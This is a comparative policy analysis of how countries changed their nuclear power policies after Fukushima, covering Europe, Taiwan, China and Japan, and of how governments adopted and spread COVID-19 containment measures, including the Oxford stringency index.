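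Switzerland's ban on new nuclear plants may not survive. The country's remaining reactors are old and supply about 30 per cent of its electricity. Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants* attributes the change of mood to climate targets and to worries about winter imports since the war in Ukraine. On 18 June 2026 parliament voted to lift the ban, as News.at reported in *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026), but the ban remains in force pending a referendum. Opponents collected more than 131,800 signatures to force the vote, far more than the 50,000 needed, and it could take place as early as 28 February 2027, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026).

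Lifting Switzerland's ban on new nuclear plants would not by itself get one built. Michel (2026), in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again—But No One Wants To*, reports that Axpo, the operator of the Beznau plant, considers the financial risk bearable only if the state takes on most of it. Alpiq, another large owner, says the question of building does not arise under present conditions. Michel thinks a new plant is unlikely to operate before 2045.

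In Italy, Fukushima interrupted a return to nuclear power. Silvio Berlusconi's government had passed a law in 2009 to build reactors again, two decades after the post-Chernobyl referendum, and hoped to get a quarter of the country's electricity from them. Opponents of the law had gathered the signatures for a second referendum before the accident. Afterwards the government declared a one-year moratorium and then repealed most of the law. Berlusconi admitted he wanted to avoid a vote that would rule out nuclear power for years. The country's highest appeal court let the referendum go ahead on what was left of the law, and on 12 and 13 June 2011 about 94 per cent of voters chose to repeal it.

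Turnout mattered more than the size of the majority, because an Italian repeal referendum is valid only if more than half the electorate votes, and none had reached that threshold since 1995. The 2011 vote on nuclear power drew nearly 55 per cent. Fukushima surely drew voters, but Italians were also voting that day on water privatisation and on a law that shielded Berlusconi from trial, so the accident cannot fully explain the turnout.

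Fifteen years later, Giorgia Meloni's government has revived plans for nuclear power in Italy. The Senate gave final approval to its nuclear law on 23 September 2026 by 81 votes to 51, with seven abstentions. The law gives the government twelve months to write detailed rules on construction, operation and waste. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that it does not authorise a plant or choose a site. The Los Angeles Times article *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that ministers want small modular reactors, which factories could in principle mass-produce, and cite energy security and climate targets.

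Local opposition blocked most of Italy's nuclear sites in the 1970s and could do so again. The Straits Times' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni's plan to restart nuclear power* cites a June poll in which 51 per cent of respondents supported a restart, but a majority opposed a plant near their homes. Opponents can also petition for a third referendum.

Belgium had already decided to phase out nuclear power before Fukushima, under a 2003 law that banned new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years. In 2009 the government agreed with the reactors' owner to run the three oldest for another ten years, but it had not changed the law by March 2011. That autumn, the parties negotiating a new coalition returned to the 2003 timetable, provided the country could find enough electricity. It could not do so in time, and governments postponed several closures until 2025. Soon after Russia invaded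 Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, until 2035.

Belgium's other five reactors closed between 2022 and 2025. Two of them shut down after parliament had repealed the phase-out in May 2025, because their French owner, Engie, was leaving the nuclear business and parliament could not force it to keep running them.

In April 2026 the Belgian government signed a letter of intent with Engie to negotiate the purchase of all seven Belgian reactors, and Engie stopped dismantling them. The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors* names Tihange 1, which closed in 2025, as a strong candidate for a restart. Belgium paid to keep the option of restarting reactors, whereas Germany let dismantling continue. The government and Engie missed deadlines in the autumn, and World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations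 extended* (2026) reports that they moved their target to 12 December. Price is one difficulty, but according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal*, only two or perhaps three of the reactors may be fit to run for longer, and the state would have to pay for the waste and dismantling of all seven.

Taiwan's exit took longer and ended in a sharper reversal. Like Japan, Taiwan lies in an earthquake zone, and Fukushima strengthened an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1980s. In November 2011 the governing Kuomintang, which favoured nuclear power, said it would not extend the 40-year licences of the six existing reactors. In 2014, after large protests, it sealed the almost finished Lungmen plant. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which had long opposed nuclear power, won the 2016 election and promised a "nuclear-free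 homeland" by 2025.

Taiwan's voters removed the 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power from the law in a 2018 referendum, but the Democratic Progressive Party government still let the reactors' licences expire. The last reactor, at Maanshan, shut down on 17 May 2025. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026) reports that nuclear power supplied 19 per cent of Taiwan's energy mix in 2011 and that fossil fuels replaced much of that supply. Gas and coal provided 83 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025.

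That August, 74.2 per cent of voters supported restarting Maanshan, but the referendum failed because the 4.34 million votes in favour fell short of the required quarter of the electorate, about 5 million (Focus Taiwan, *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart*, 2026). The DPP changed course anyway. In March 2026 President Lai Ching-te announced that the process of restarting two plants had begun, citing the electricity needs of the artificial intelligence industry.

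Fear of a Chinese blockade was another reason. That month, a member of parliament cited an American war game in which Taiwan ran out of natural gas after ten days. Ukraine and Armenia had returned to nuclear power in the 1990s because they lacked secure fuel supplies. In Taiwan, the prospect of a shortage was enough to change the position of a party that had campaigned against reactors for decades.

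On 24 September 2026, Taiwan's nuclear regulator approved the restart plan for the Maanshan nuclear plant, according to UA.News' *Taiwan regulator approves Maanshan nuclear plant restart plan*. Before the plant can restart, Taipower, the state electricity company, must check its equipment and earthquake resistance and submit the results for another review. The economics minister has said the plant could restart in 2028 at the earliest, but environmental groups expect Taipower's work alone to take two to five years.

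## Countries that kept nuclear power after Fukushima

Most of the roughly thirty countries that run nuclear power stations kept them after Fukushima. France strengthened its reactors against extreme events. China approved no new reactors for 19 months, then went back to building them at a fast pace. Japan generated no nuclear power for almost two years, but its parliament never voted to give it up.

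### The European stress tests

In March 2011 EU leaders asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. These "stress tests" measured how far conditions could exceed a plant's design limits before the plant could no longer cool its fuel. Operators had to work out, for example, how long a reactor would stay safe if a flood cut off all its electricity.

The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) describes how the stress tests worked. Operators assessed their own plants, and national regulators checked the results and wrote reports. Teams of experts, mostly from the member states, reviewed those reports between January and April 2012 and visited 23 sites. The tests covered all 132 working reactors in the EU, and Switzerland and Ukraine also took part.

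At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or their main source of cooling. Ten reactors had no earthquake instruments on site. Many plants still lacked protection that governments had agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Nearly every plant needed improvements, but the national regulators found no technical reason to close any of them. The Commission had no power to make that judgement itself because each country remained legally responsible for nuclear safety.

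Governments that took part in the same tests made opposite decisions about nuclear power. Germany passed its phase-out law four months before operators' final reports were due, and Switzerland had decided even earlier, so the results cannot have influenced either decision. Belgium returned to its old closing dates, although its regulator had found no need to shut any plant. Britain and France ordered improvements and kept planning new reactors. Neither the tests nor the report of Germany's Reactor Safety Commission could settle whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

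Some regulators and industry representatives had reservations about how the Commission reached its conclusions, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests show room for EU improvement*. The tests did not cover emergency plans for the surrounding population, although campaigners had wanted them included. At 111 of the 132 reactors, more than 100,000 people lived within 30 kilometres.

The European Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and €10 billion to €25 billion in total. The low ends of these ranges do not match, since 132 reactors at €30 million each would cost only about €4 billion. Even the highest estimate was small compared with the price of replacing the reactors.

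### France

In France the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) ran the tests alongside a wider national review. It reported in January 2012 that no reactor had to close immediately, but that EDF, the state-controlled electricity company, had to make its plants better able to withstand extreme events.

That June, ASN ordered EDF to give every plant a "hardened safety core", a limited set of equipment that should keep working even after an earthquake or flood worse than the plant was designed to withstand. It includes an extra diesel generator for each reactor, a separate source of cooling water and a protected emergency centre. EDF also formed a rapid response force that can bring pumps, generators and crews to any plant within 24 hours. EDF was due to install the extra generators by the end of 2018 but did not finish until 2021.

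France's legal limit on nuclear power came from an election deal. In November 2011 the Socialists and Greens agreed to close 24 of the country's 58 reactors by 2025. François Hollande, the Socialist candidate, promised only to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to 50 per cent by 2025 and to close Fessenheim, the oldest plant. He won the presidency in May 2012, and his energy law of August 2015 included the 50 per cent target. The law also capped nuclear capacity at 63.2 gigawatts, almost exactly what France already had, so EDF would have to close old reactors before it could open a new one at Flamanville.

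In November 2017 Nicolas Hulot, the environment minister and a well-known environmentalist, admitted that France could not meet the target on time without burning more fossil fuel. Two years later parliament moved the date to 2035, and in June 2023 it abolished both the target and the cap. EDF closed Fessenheim's two reactors in 2020, the only French power reactors to close in the fifteen years after Fukushima.

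France shut down more reactors because of a domestic fault than in response to Fukushima. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of one reactor, and by the following spring it had taken 12 of its 56 reactors offline to check for the same problem. In 2022 France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in more than forty years. President Emmanuel Macron still kept to the plan he had announced in February 2022 to build six new reactors and possibly eight more.

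EDF plans to build the first two reactors at Penly, on the Channel coast, and to start the first in about 2038. In December 2025 it estimated that all six would cost €72.8 billion in 2020 prices. Flamanville 3, its most recent reactor, joined the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the original budget. Cost is now a bigger obstacle to French nuclear power than public fear of an accident.

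### China

When the tsunami struck Fukushima, China had 13 working reactors and was building more than 25 others, the largest programme in the world. On 16 March 2011 its cabinet, the State Council, stopped approving new plants and ordered safety inspections of existing ones. Work continued on reactors already under construction, but China began building no new ones in 2011, after starting ten in 2010.

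The inspections took about nine months. Inspectors found that the flood defences at Qinshan, China's oldest plant, were too low, and that some plants had no proper procedures for a severe accident. The regulator ordered a higher sea wall at Qinshan, and mobile pumps and generators for plants across the country.

On 24 October 2012 China's State Council allowed approvals to resume, with three conditions. It would approve only a small number of projects, new reactors would have to meet the latest safety standards, and until 2015 they could be built only on the coast. An inland plant draws its cooling water from a river, which may run low in a drought and may also supply millions of people with drinking water. Companies had already prepared sites in the inland provinces of Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi. The coastal restriction remained after 2015, and more than a decade after the 2012 decision China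 still had no inland nuclear power station.

Fukushima's effect on China looks larger when measured against the country's earlier targets than by its number of reactors. In 2010 officials were discussing 70 gigawatts or more of nuclear capacity by 2020. The plan of October 2012 lowered this to 58, and China reached about 50. The shortfall of about 20 gigawatts from the 2010 figure roughly equals the capacity of all 17 reactors that Germany had in 2011. Fukushima cannot explain all of it, because the early targets were ambitious, demand for electricity grew more slowly in the mid-2010s, and new reactor designs took years longer to build than planned.

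Public opposition has had some influence in China, mostly over individual sites. Protests led officials to cancel a uranium processing plant in Guangdong province in 2013 and to suspend plans for a fuel reprocessing plant in Lianyungang in 2016. The protests did not lead to a national campaign against reactors.

China's State Council approved at least ten new reactors every year from 2022 to 2025. By 2026 the country had about 60 in operation and more than 30 under construction. Nuclear power still supplied only about 5 per cent of its electricity, so China could have stopped building reactors more easily than France could have closed its own.

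### Japan's shutdown without a ban

Japan's reactors went offline one at a time. Each had to stop for an inspection at least every 13 months, and by custom its owner asked the prefecture's governor and the host town's mayor for consent before restarting it. National law did not require their consent, but companies had promised in local safety agreements to consult them, and after Fukushima few companies were willing to restart a reactor without their approval.

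In June 2011 Japan's industry minister, Banri Kaieda, declared that reactors were safe and asked officials in Saga prefecture to let two reactors at the Genkai plant restart. Genkai's mayor agreed on 4 July. Two days later the government announced that reactors would have to pass stress tests like the European ones before restarting, and the mayor withdrew his consent.

Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to close its Hamaoka plant because seismologists expected a major earthquake there within thirty years. The company agreed in May 2011. Kan had no legal power to order the closure, though many accounts call his request an order.

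Japan's last working reactor, Tomari 3, stopped in May 2012, leaving the country without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years, according to Nippon.com's timeline *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). The government feared a summer power shortage around Osaka, which had depended heavily on nuclear power, so Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda approved the restart of two reactors at the Ohi plant under provisional safety rules. The governor of Fukui prefecture consented, but tens of thousands of people protested outside Noda's office. The reactors ran from July 2012 until September 2013, when they stopped for inspection and Japan again had no nuclear power.

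In September 2012 Japan's Democratic Party government, under Yoshihiko Noda, proposed ending nuclear power in the 2030s. Business groups objected, and the cabinet did not formally adopt the plan. The next government could drop the goal without repealing any law.

Shinzo Abe's government took office after Japan's election of 16 December 2012. His Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had promoted nuclear power for decades, won 294 of the 480 seats in the lower house. Its victory does not show that voters wanted the reactors restarted. The LDP got about 28 per cent of the party-list vote, and fewer votes than when it lost power in 2009. It had promised only to decide on restarts within three years, and several anti-nuclear parties competed for the same voters.

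### Did the shutdown cost more lives than the accident?

Japan replaced its lost nuclear output mainly with imported gas, coal and oil. Fossil fuels supplied 62 per cent of its electricity in the 2010 financial year and 88 per cent in 2013, and the government put the extra cost of fuel at 3.6 trillion yen. Household electricity prices rose by about a fifth.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that higher electricity prices in Japan after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident. Prices rose by up to 38 per cent in some regions and very little in others because regional electricity companies had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. They compared electricity use and deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities as prices changed, accounting for temperature. They found that when prices rose, people used less electricity and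 more of them died in very cold weather.

A study of 21 Japanese cities estimated that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths there from 2011 to 2014. It put the accident's toll at 1,362, counting 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and citing a projection of 130 from radiation. Because the cities' estimate is lower than that toll, the claim that prices killed more people than the accident depends on deaths in the rest of the country. The cities had 28 per cent of Japan's population, so if prices had the same effect everywhere, the national total would be about 4,600. That would exceed the accident's toll even with the later count of more than 2,000 evacuation deaths. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), the journal version of the study, keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident from its summary.

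A reader made the main objection in a comment on *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), a blog post named after the paper. The reader argued that a precaution accepts a fairly certain harm to avoid a small chance of a much larger one. The deaths from the shutdown should therefore be compared with those that another accident might have caused if the reactors had kept running, not with those from Fukushima itself.

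The objection is valid, but a rough calculation still does not justify the shutdown. Japan had 48 reactors outside Fukushima Daiichi. At the world's accident rate up to 2011, about 1 in 7,250 per reactor per year, the chance of a severe accident at one of them over four years would have been about 1 in 38. For the expected deaths to equal 4,600, that accident would have had to kill about 170,000 people. However, Fukushima had just shown that at least one Japanese company had underestimated tsunamis, so the true risk may have been higher. If it was ten times the world average, the accident would have had to kill about 17,000 people, still several times the toll of the Fukushima evacuation.

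Research by He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, gives a more serious reason to doubt the role of prices. They studied the government's campaigns to save electricity, which set different targets for different regions and years, and found that motives other than money explained most of the fall in electricity use. They also found that the campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context gives their estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year, mostly among the elderly.

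Losing nuclear power could lead to both higher prices and stricter energy-saving targets in the same region, so their effects are hard to separate. Some of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attributed to prices may have come from the energy-saving campaigns. In either case, a government could have prevented some of these deaths without restarting a reactor, by helping old people with their bills and telling them to keep the heating or air conditioning on. Neidell and colleagues also did not count deaths from the extra air pollution, so their figure leaves out part of the shutdown's harm.

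### A new regulator, governors and courts

Before the accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced it, and in July 2013 the NRA introduced standards that applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. Operators had to plan for larger earthquakes and tsunamis and install more backup power. They also had to build an antiterrorism facility, from which staff could cool the reactor if an attack destroyed its control room.

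Sendai 1 was the first reactor to restart under these standards, in August 2015, but it had to stop in March 2020 because its owner missed the deadline for the antiterrorism facility. In November 2024 the NRA rejected a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga 2, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. Owners decided that many older reactors were not worth upgrading. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, 21 have closed permanently, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants.

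Reactors often could not restart as soon as the NRA approved them. In December 2017 the NRA approved reactors 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which belongs to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from preparing the reactors for operation because of security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's pass to enter the control room. It lifted the ban in December 2023, but the governor of Niigata prefecture, Hideyo Hanazumi, did not consent to the restart until November 2025.

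CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant* (2026) points out that the plant's electricity goes to Tokyo and the surrounding region, hundreds of kilometres away, so Niigata had little to gain from agreeing to a restart. Governors like Hanazumi gained an effective veto without any change in the law. Local officials would have had to persuade someone to stop the reactors while they were running, but once the reactors had shut down for inspection, officials could keep them closed by withholding consent.

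Japanese courts have also stopped reactors, through injunctions that take effect even while the company appeals. In March 2016 a court in Otsu stopped two reactors at Takahama that had restarted weeks earlier. The plaintiffs lived in a neighbouring prefecture, and the company had not needed that prefecture's governor to consent to the restart. A higher court lifted the injunction a year later. The Hiroshima High Court stopped another reactor, Ikata 3, in December 2017 because of the risk from a volcano about 130 kilometres away, and again in January 2020. It later let the reactor restart both times. Other judges refused to stop reactors, as at Sendai in 2015. The companies lost months or years of output, but no injunction closed a reactor permanently.

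### Japan's position in 2026

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 restarted on 21 January 2026, the first TEPCO reactor to do so since the accident. The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026) describes its new safeguards, including a sea wall 15 metres above sea level, equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions and several backup power sources. Alarms interrupted the restart twice, and commercial operation began on 16 April, about 50 days late, according to Jiji Press' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* (2026). CNA reports that TEPCO has spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen on safety at the plant since 2011, and that half the workers at reactor 6 had never worked at an operating plant.

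The reactor TEPCO restarted at the world's largest nuclear plant was the fifteenth to restart in Japan. The Straits Times' *Japan's TEPCO restarts world's biggest nuclear plant* (2026) compares the fifteen with the 33 reactors that could still operate, while Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, compares them with the original 54. The first comparison better shows how many more reactors could restart, and the second how much of its fleet Japan has lost. The fifteen do not all run at once. Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection* reports that Genkai 3, for example, was offline for inspection from 30 June to 27 October 2026.

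Nuclear power supplied about 9 per cent of Japan's electricity in 2025, less than half the 20 to 22 per cent the government had planned for 2030. Government support for nuclear power has recovered much more than output. A law of May 2023 lets reactors operate for more than 60 years by not counting certain periods when they were shut down. In February 2025 the government removed from its energy plan a promise to depend on nuclear power as little as possible, and said it would make the most of existing plants. According to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*, the government expected new data centres for AI to increase demand for electricity. In July 2026 it announced plans to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

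Public opinion has also shifted. An Asahi Shimbun poll in February 2023, a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fuel prices, found that 51 per cent favoured restarting reactors and 42 per cent opposed it.

The recovery can easily stall, as it did at Hamaoka. In January 2026 it became public that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for the plant, and in July the NRA announced that the company had tried to cover up evidence. In September Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there.

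In November 2026 TEPCO said that the antiterrorism facility for reactor 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa would take more than a year longer than planned, which will probably delay the reactor's restart again. Reactor 6 will have to stop unless its own facility is ready by April 2031, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant*. Its spent fuel pool is already 88 per cent full, and Yamaguchi reports that the pools at three Japanese plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will fill up within five years. Japan still has no permanent site for its most radioactive waste.

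### Germany, France, China and Japan compared

The percentages show nuclear power's share of each country's electricity in 2010, 2012 and 2025.

| Country | Before the accident | One year after | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17 reactors, 23%. Lives extended in 2010 | Nine reactors, 16%. Phase-out by 2022 in law | No reactors, 0%. No plan to return |
| France | 58 reactors, 74%. One under construction | 58 reactors, 75%. Safety upgrades on the way | 57 reactors, about 68%. Six more planned |
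| China | 13 reactors, 2%. More than 25 under construction | 16 reactors, 2%. New approvals suspended | About 60 reactors, about 5%. More than 30 under construction |
| Japan | 54 reactors, 29%. Expansion planned | Two reactors running, 2%. No legal ban | 33 usable reactors, 15 of them restarted, 9%. Replacements planned |

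## COVID-19 containment policies

Unlike a nuclear accident or an oil spill, COVID-19 harmed every country. Governments also restricted people instead of a failed technology. They closed schools, banned gatherings and told people to stay at home.

The pandemic was less of a shared shock than Fukushima because it reached countries at different times. Governments could all read the same reports from Wuhan in January 2020, but Italy had a large outbreak in February, while New Zealand did not find its first case until 28 February. Earlier policy matters less than it did for nuclear power, because hardly any country had containment restrictions before 2020, though countries differed in their emergency laws, hospitals and experience of epidemics. Governments could also impose or lift restrictions within days, and many did so several times in a year.

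### The Oxford stringency index

Many comparisons of pandemic policy use the stringency index of the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 1,500 volunteers read government websites and news reports to record each day's rules in 185 countries from 2020 to 2022.

The index is the average of nine components. Eight are restrictions, and the ninth is whether the government runs a public information campaign. Volunteers graded each component from 0, for no measure, up to a maximum of 2, 3 or 4. Schools, for example, get a 3 if all of them must close, a 2 if only some levels must, and a 1 if they stay open with significant precautions. The grade then becomes a score between 0 and 100:

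*score* = 100 × (*v* − *d*) / *N*

where *v* is the grade, *N* the highest possible grade, and *d* a deduction of 0.5 if the rule covers only part of the country. The deduction does not apply to international travel, and a grade of 0 always scores 0. Hale and colleagues give this example of one country on one day:

| Component | Highest grade | Grade | Whole country? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
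| School closing | 3 | 2 | Yes | 66.7 |
| Workplace closing | 3 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Cancelling public events | 2 | 2 | No | 75 |
| Limits on gatherings | 4 | 2 | No | 37.5 |
| Closing public transport | 2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Stay-at-home rules | 3 | 1 | No | 16.7 |
| Limits on internal movement | 2 | 1 | Yes | 50 |
| Limits on international travel | 4 | 3 | – | 75 |
| Information campaign | 2 | 2 | No | 75 |

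The scores add up to about 396, and dividing by nine gives an index of 44.

Every component of the index has the same weight, so an information campaign can add as many points as closing every school in the country, about 11. A government that only closes its borders and runs an information campaign scores about 22.

The index records government rules rather than people's behaviour, so a curfew raises it even if everyone ignores the curfew, and voluntarily staying at home does not raise it. Hale and colleagues warn that it does not measure how well governments enforced their rules or whether the rules were appropriate. It also leaves out testing and contact tracing, which the tracker counts in a separate index. The effects of the same rules could also differ across countries. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness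 of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, studied the first wave in 40 countries and estimated that restrictions worked better in Switzerland and New Zealand than in France and Singapore.

The national figure can also mislead when rules vary within a country, because it reflects the strictest region (Roser, 2021, *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?*). The index deducts only half a grade when a rule is regional, so a lockdown in one province can make a mostly open country look closed.

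Small differences between countries' scores mean little, because two volunteers who graded the same policy independently agreed about two-thirds of the time, and reviewers changed 18 per cent of all entries. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Anania and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, also counted missing data as zero, which lowered the scores of countries with poor records.

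### Imitation in March 2020

In mid-March 2020, nearly every government tightened its rules at the same time. Hale and colleagues plotted 183 countries on an index that combines health measures with restrictions, and nearly all of them passed 50 within the same two weeks. Most had not yet recorded ten deaths. The researchers call this a "copycat effect", as policymakers had little information beyond news from China and northern Italy.

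In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether governments were copying one another. They used the Oxford data for 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. They noted when each country introduced five nationwide measures: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country and running an information campaign. Almost 80 per cent of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks.

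They then fitted a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen:

*h*ᵢⱼ(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · exp(β*X*ᵢ)

Here *h*ᵢⱼ(*t*) is the rate at which country *i*, if it has not yet adopted measure *j*, does so *t* days after its first case. The baseline rate *h*₀ is common to all countries, and *X* contains influences such as deaths, income, hospital beds and the number of earlier adopters in the region. The model gives a hazard ratio for each influence, where a ratio above 1 means faster adoption and one below 1 means slower.

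Each earlier adoption in the same region multiplied the rate of adoption by 1.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). Three more adopters would therefore make a government about 2.3 times as likely to act on a given day. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of timing, weaker than what nearby governments had done. Using confirmed cases instead of deaths did not change the main results.

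Part of this result may come from shared alarm instead of imitation. The number of earlier adopters could only rise during March, so anything that frightened all governments that month, such as reports from Italian hospitals, would make neighbours look more influential. Sebhatu and colleagues checked for this, and their main results held after they accounted for the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March. Adoptions within a region also had a stronger effect than adoptions across the whole OECD. Official case counts were also unreliable because tests were scarce, which could make conditions at home look less important than they were.

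Border closures are a better test of whether governments imitated each other than school closures. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that national pandemic plans already included closing schools, so governments could have acted alike just by following their own plans. Closing borders was not in those plans. *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?* found that when neighbours adopted travel restrictions, a country's own rate of adoption rose by 30 to 45 per cent, depending on the model. The estimate accounts for the number of cases in neighbouring countries, and cases at home had no significant effect.

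Neither study can show whether governments were learning from their neighbours or protecting themselves from blame. A minister who closes schools after five nearby governments have done so may think those governments know something, or may fear being the only one who did nothing if children fall ill. Advice from the World Health Organization (WHO) does not explain the wave of school closures. According to *The global viralization of policies*, the WHO's first report on China recommended only that countries with imported cases consider closing schools. A year later, European governments similarly followed one another in suspending a COVID-19 vaccine.

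### Five countries after the first wave

Governments diverged once they began to lift restrictions. Hale and colleagues describe two broad strategies. "Zero Covid" governments tried to eliminate the virus with strict lockdowns and then keep it out with travel controls. Others, mostly in Europe, Africa and the Americas, tried to limit its spread while keeping society as open as they could.

Countries with few infections imposed each new stay-at-home order at a lower number of daily cases than the one before, while countries with many infections waited longer each time. The countries with few infections acted earlier because even a small outbreak threatened their progress.

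The table compares five countries at their first peak in 2020 and in the middle of January 2021. The index values are approximate.

| Country | First peak, 2020 | January 2021 | Main legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 80 (February) | High 70s | Infectious disease law, which lets authorities seal off an area |
| New Zealand | 96 (April) | 22 | Health and emergency laws, then a special COVID-19 law |
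| South Korea | About 80 (April) | Low 60s | Infectious disease law, widened after an epidemic in 2015 |
| Sweden | About 65 (April) | About 70 | Disease and public order laws, then a temporary pandemic law |
| United States | About 73 (April) | About 72 | State governors' emergency powers, federal control of borders |

New Zealand went into a national lockdown on 25 March 2020, before its first death. It scored the maximum on eight components and two out of three for stay-at-home rules, because people could still go out for exercise and shopping. By June it had lifted almost every rule except the closed border. In January 2021 its score was 22, less than a third of Sweden's, although New Zealand was pursuing a much more ambitious goal. People could go to concerts because so few travellers could enter the country.

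In August 2020 New Zealand's High Court ruled that ordering people to stay at home had been justified, but that the order had no proper legal basis for its first nine days. By then the lockdown was over, and parliament had passed a special law in May. As with the American drilling moratorium, the courts made the government justify its powers more carefully but did not undo its policy.

China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. A year later much of the country was living fairly normally, but the authorities had barred the 11 million people of Shijiazhuang, near Beijing, from leaving the city. Because the index scores each country by its strictest region, China's score was still in the high 70s.

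South Korea closed schools and some businesses, limited gatherings, and relied heavily on testing and contact tracing, but never ordered the whole population to stay at home. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015, parliament let health officials collect phone location and card payment data to trace infected people's contacts. The stringency index does not include contact tracing, so South Korea's score leaves out one of the most distinctive parts of its response.

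Sweden's constitution does not provide for a state of emergency in peacetime, and its disease law relied mainly on voluntary co-operation. In March 2020 the government limited public gatherings to 50 people and moved teaching for older pupils online, but primary schools stayed open. *The geography of COVID-19 in Sweden* (Florida and Mellander, 2021) notes that the country had no mandatory lockdown and essentially no regional differences in policy during the first wave. After a severe second wave, parliament passed a temporary law, effective 10 January 2021, that let the government limit the number of people in shops and close shops if necessary.

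In the United States, the president could restrict entry from abroad, but state governors decided whether people had to stay at home. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March 2020, and more than 40 states had done so by mid-April. Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's order in May. The national score hardly changed between the two dates, even though individual states had tightened and loosened their rules.

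Most elimination strategies ended as the virus became more contagious. New Zealand began to abandon its strategy in October 2021, during a lockdown in Auckland that lasted 107 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did countries with stricter COVID-19 lockdowns stop the spread after all?* China continued for another year and confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes in spring 2022. It dropped most of its controls that December, after protests in several cities and outbreaks that officials could no longer contain.

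### Capacity, trust and political institutions

In Europe, more capable governments reacted later to COVID-19, according to Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021) in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*. They studied up to 31 countries until 1 April 2020 and judged how quickly each responded by how many confirmed cases it had when it announced school closures or a national lockdown, counting more cases as a slower response.

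Differences between countries are given here in standard deviations, a measure of how widely countries vary. A country one standard deviation higher in government effectiveness had almost 200 per cent more cases when it closed its schools, and a country one standard deviation higher in trust between citizens had 240 per cent more. Countries that scored higher on an index of readiness for health emergencies also acted later.

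Toshkov and colleagues suggest that governments with weak health systems knew they could not cope with a large outbreak, while capable governments were overconfident. Some of the gap in cases arose because the virus reached several rich western European countries first, so they had less warning. But when the researchers accounted for the date of the first case, income and hospital capacity, more effective governments still had about twice as many cases at closure. Richer countries may also have tested more people, and so recorded more cases at the same stage of an outbreak.

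Other studies agree with some of these findings and contradict others.

| Study | Measures | Effective government | Democracy or freedom | More hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshkov and colleagues | School closures and lockdowns in Europe | Slower | Slower | Faster |
| Sebhatu and colleagues | Five national measures in the OECD | Not tested | Slower | Slower |
| *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?* | International travel restrictions | No clear effect | No clear effect | Faster |

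The European and OECD studies probably have conflicting results on hospital beds because they cover different countries. Japan and South Korea have the most beds per person in the OECD, and both found their first cases in January but avoided a national lockdown. Several of the European countries with the most beds are in the east and closed early. The studies include at most 31 and 36 countries respectively, so a few countries can reverse a result.

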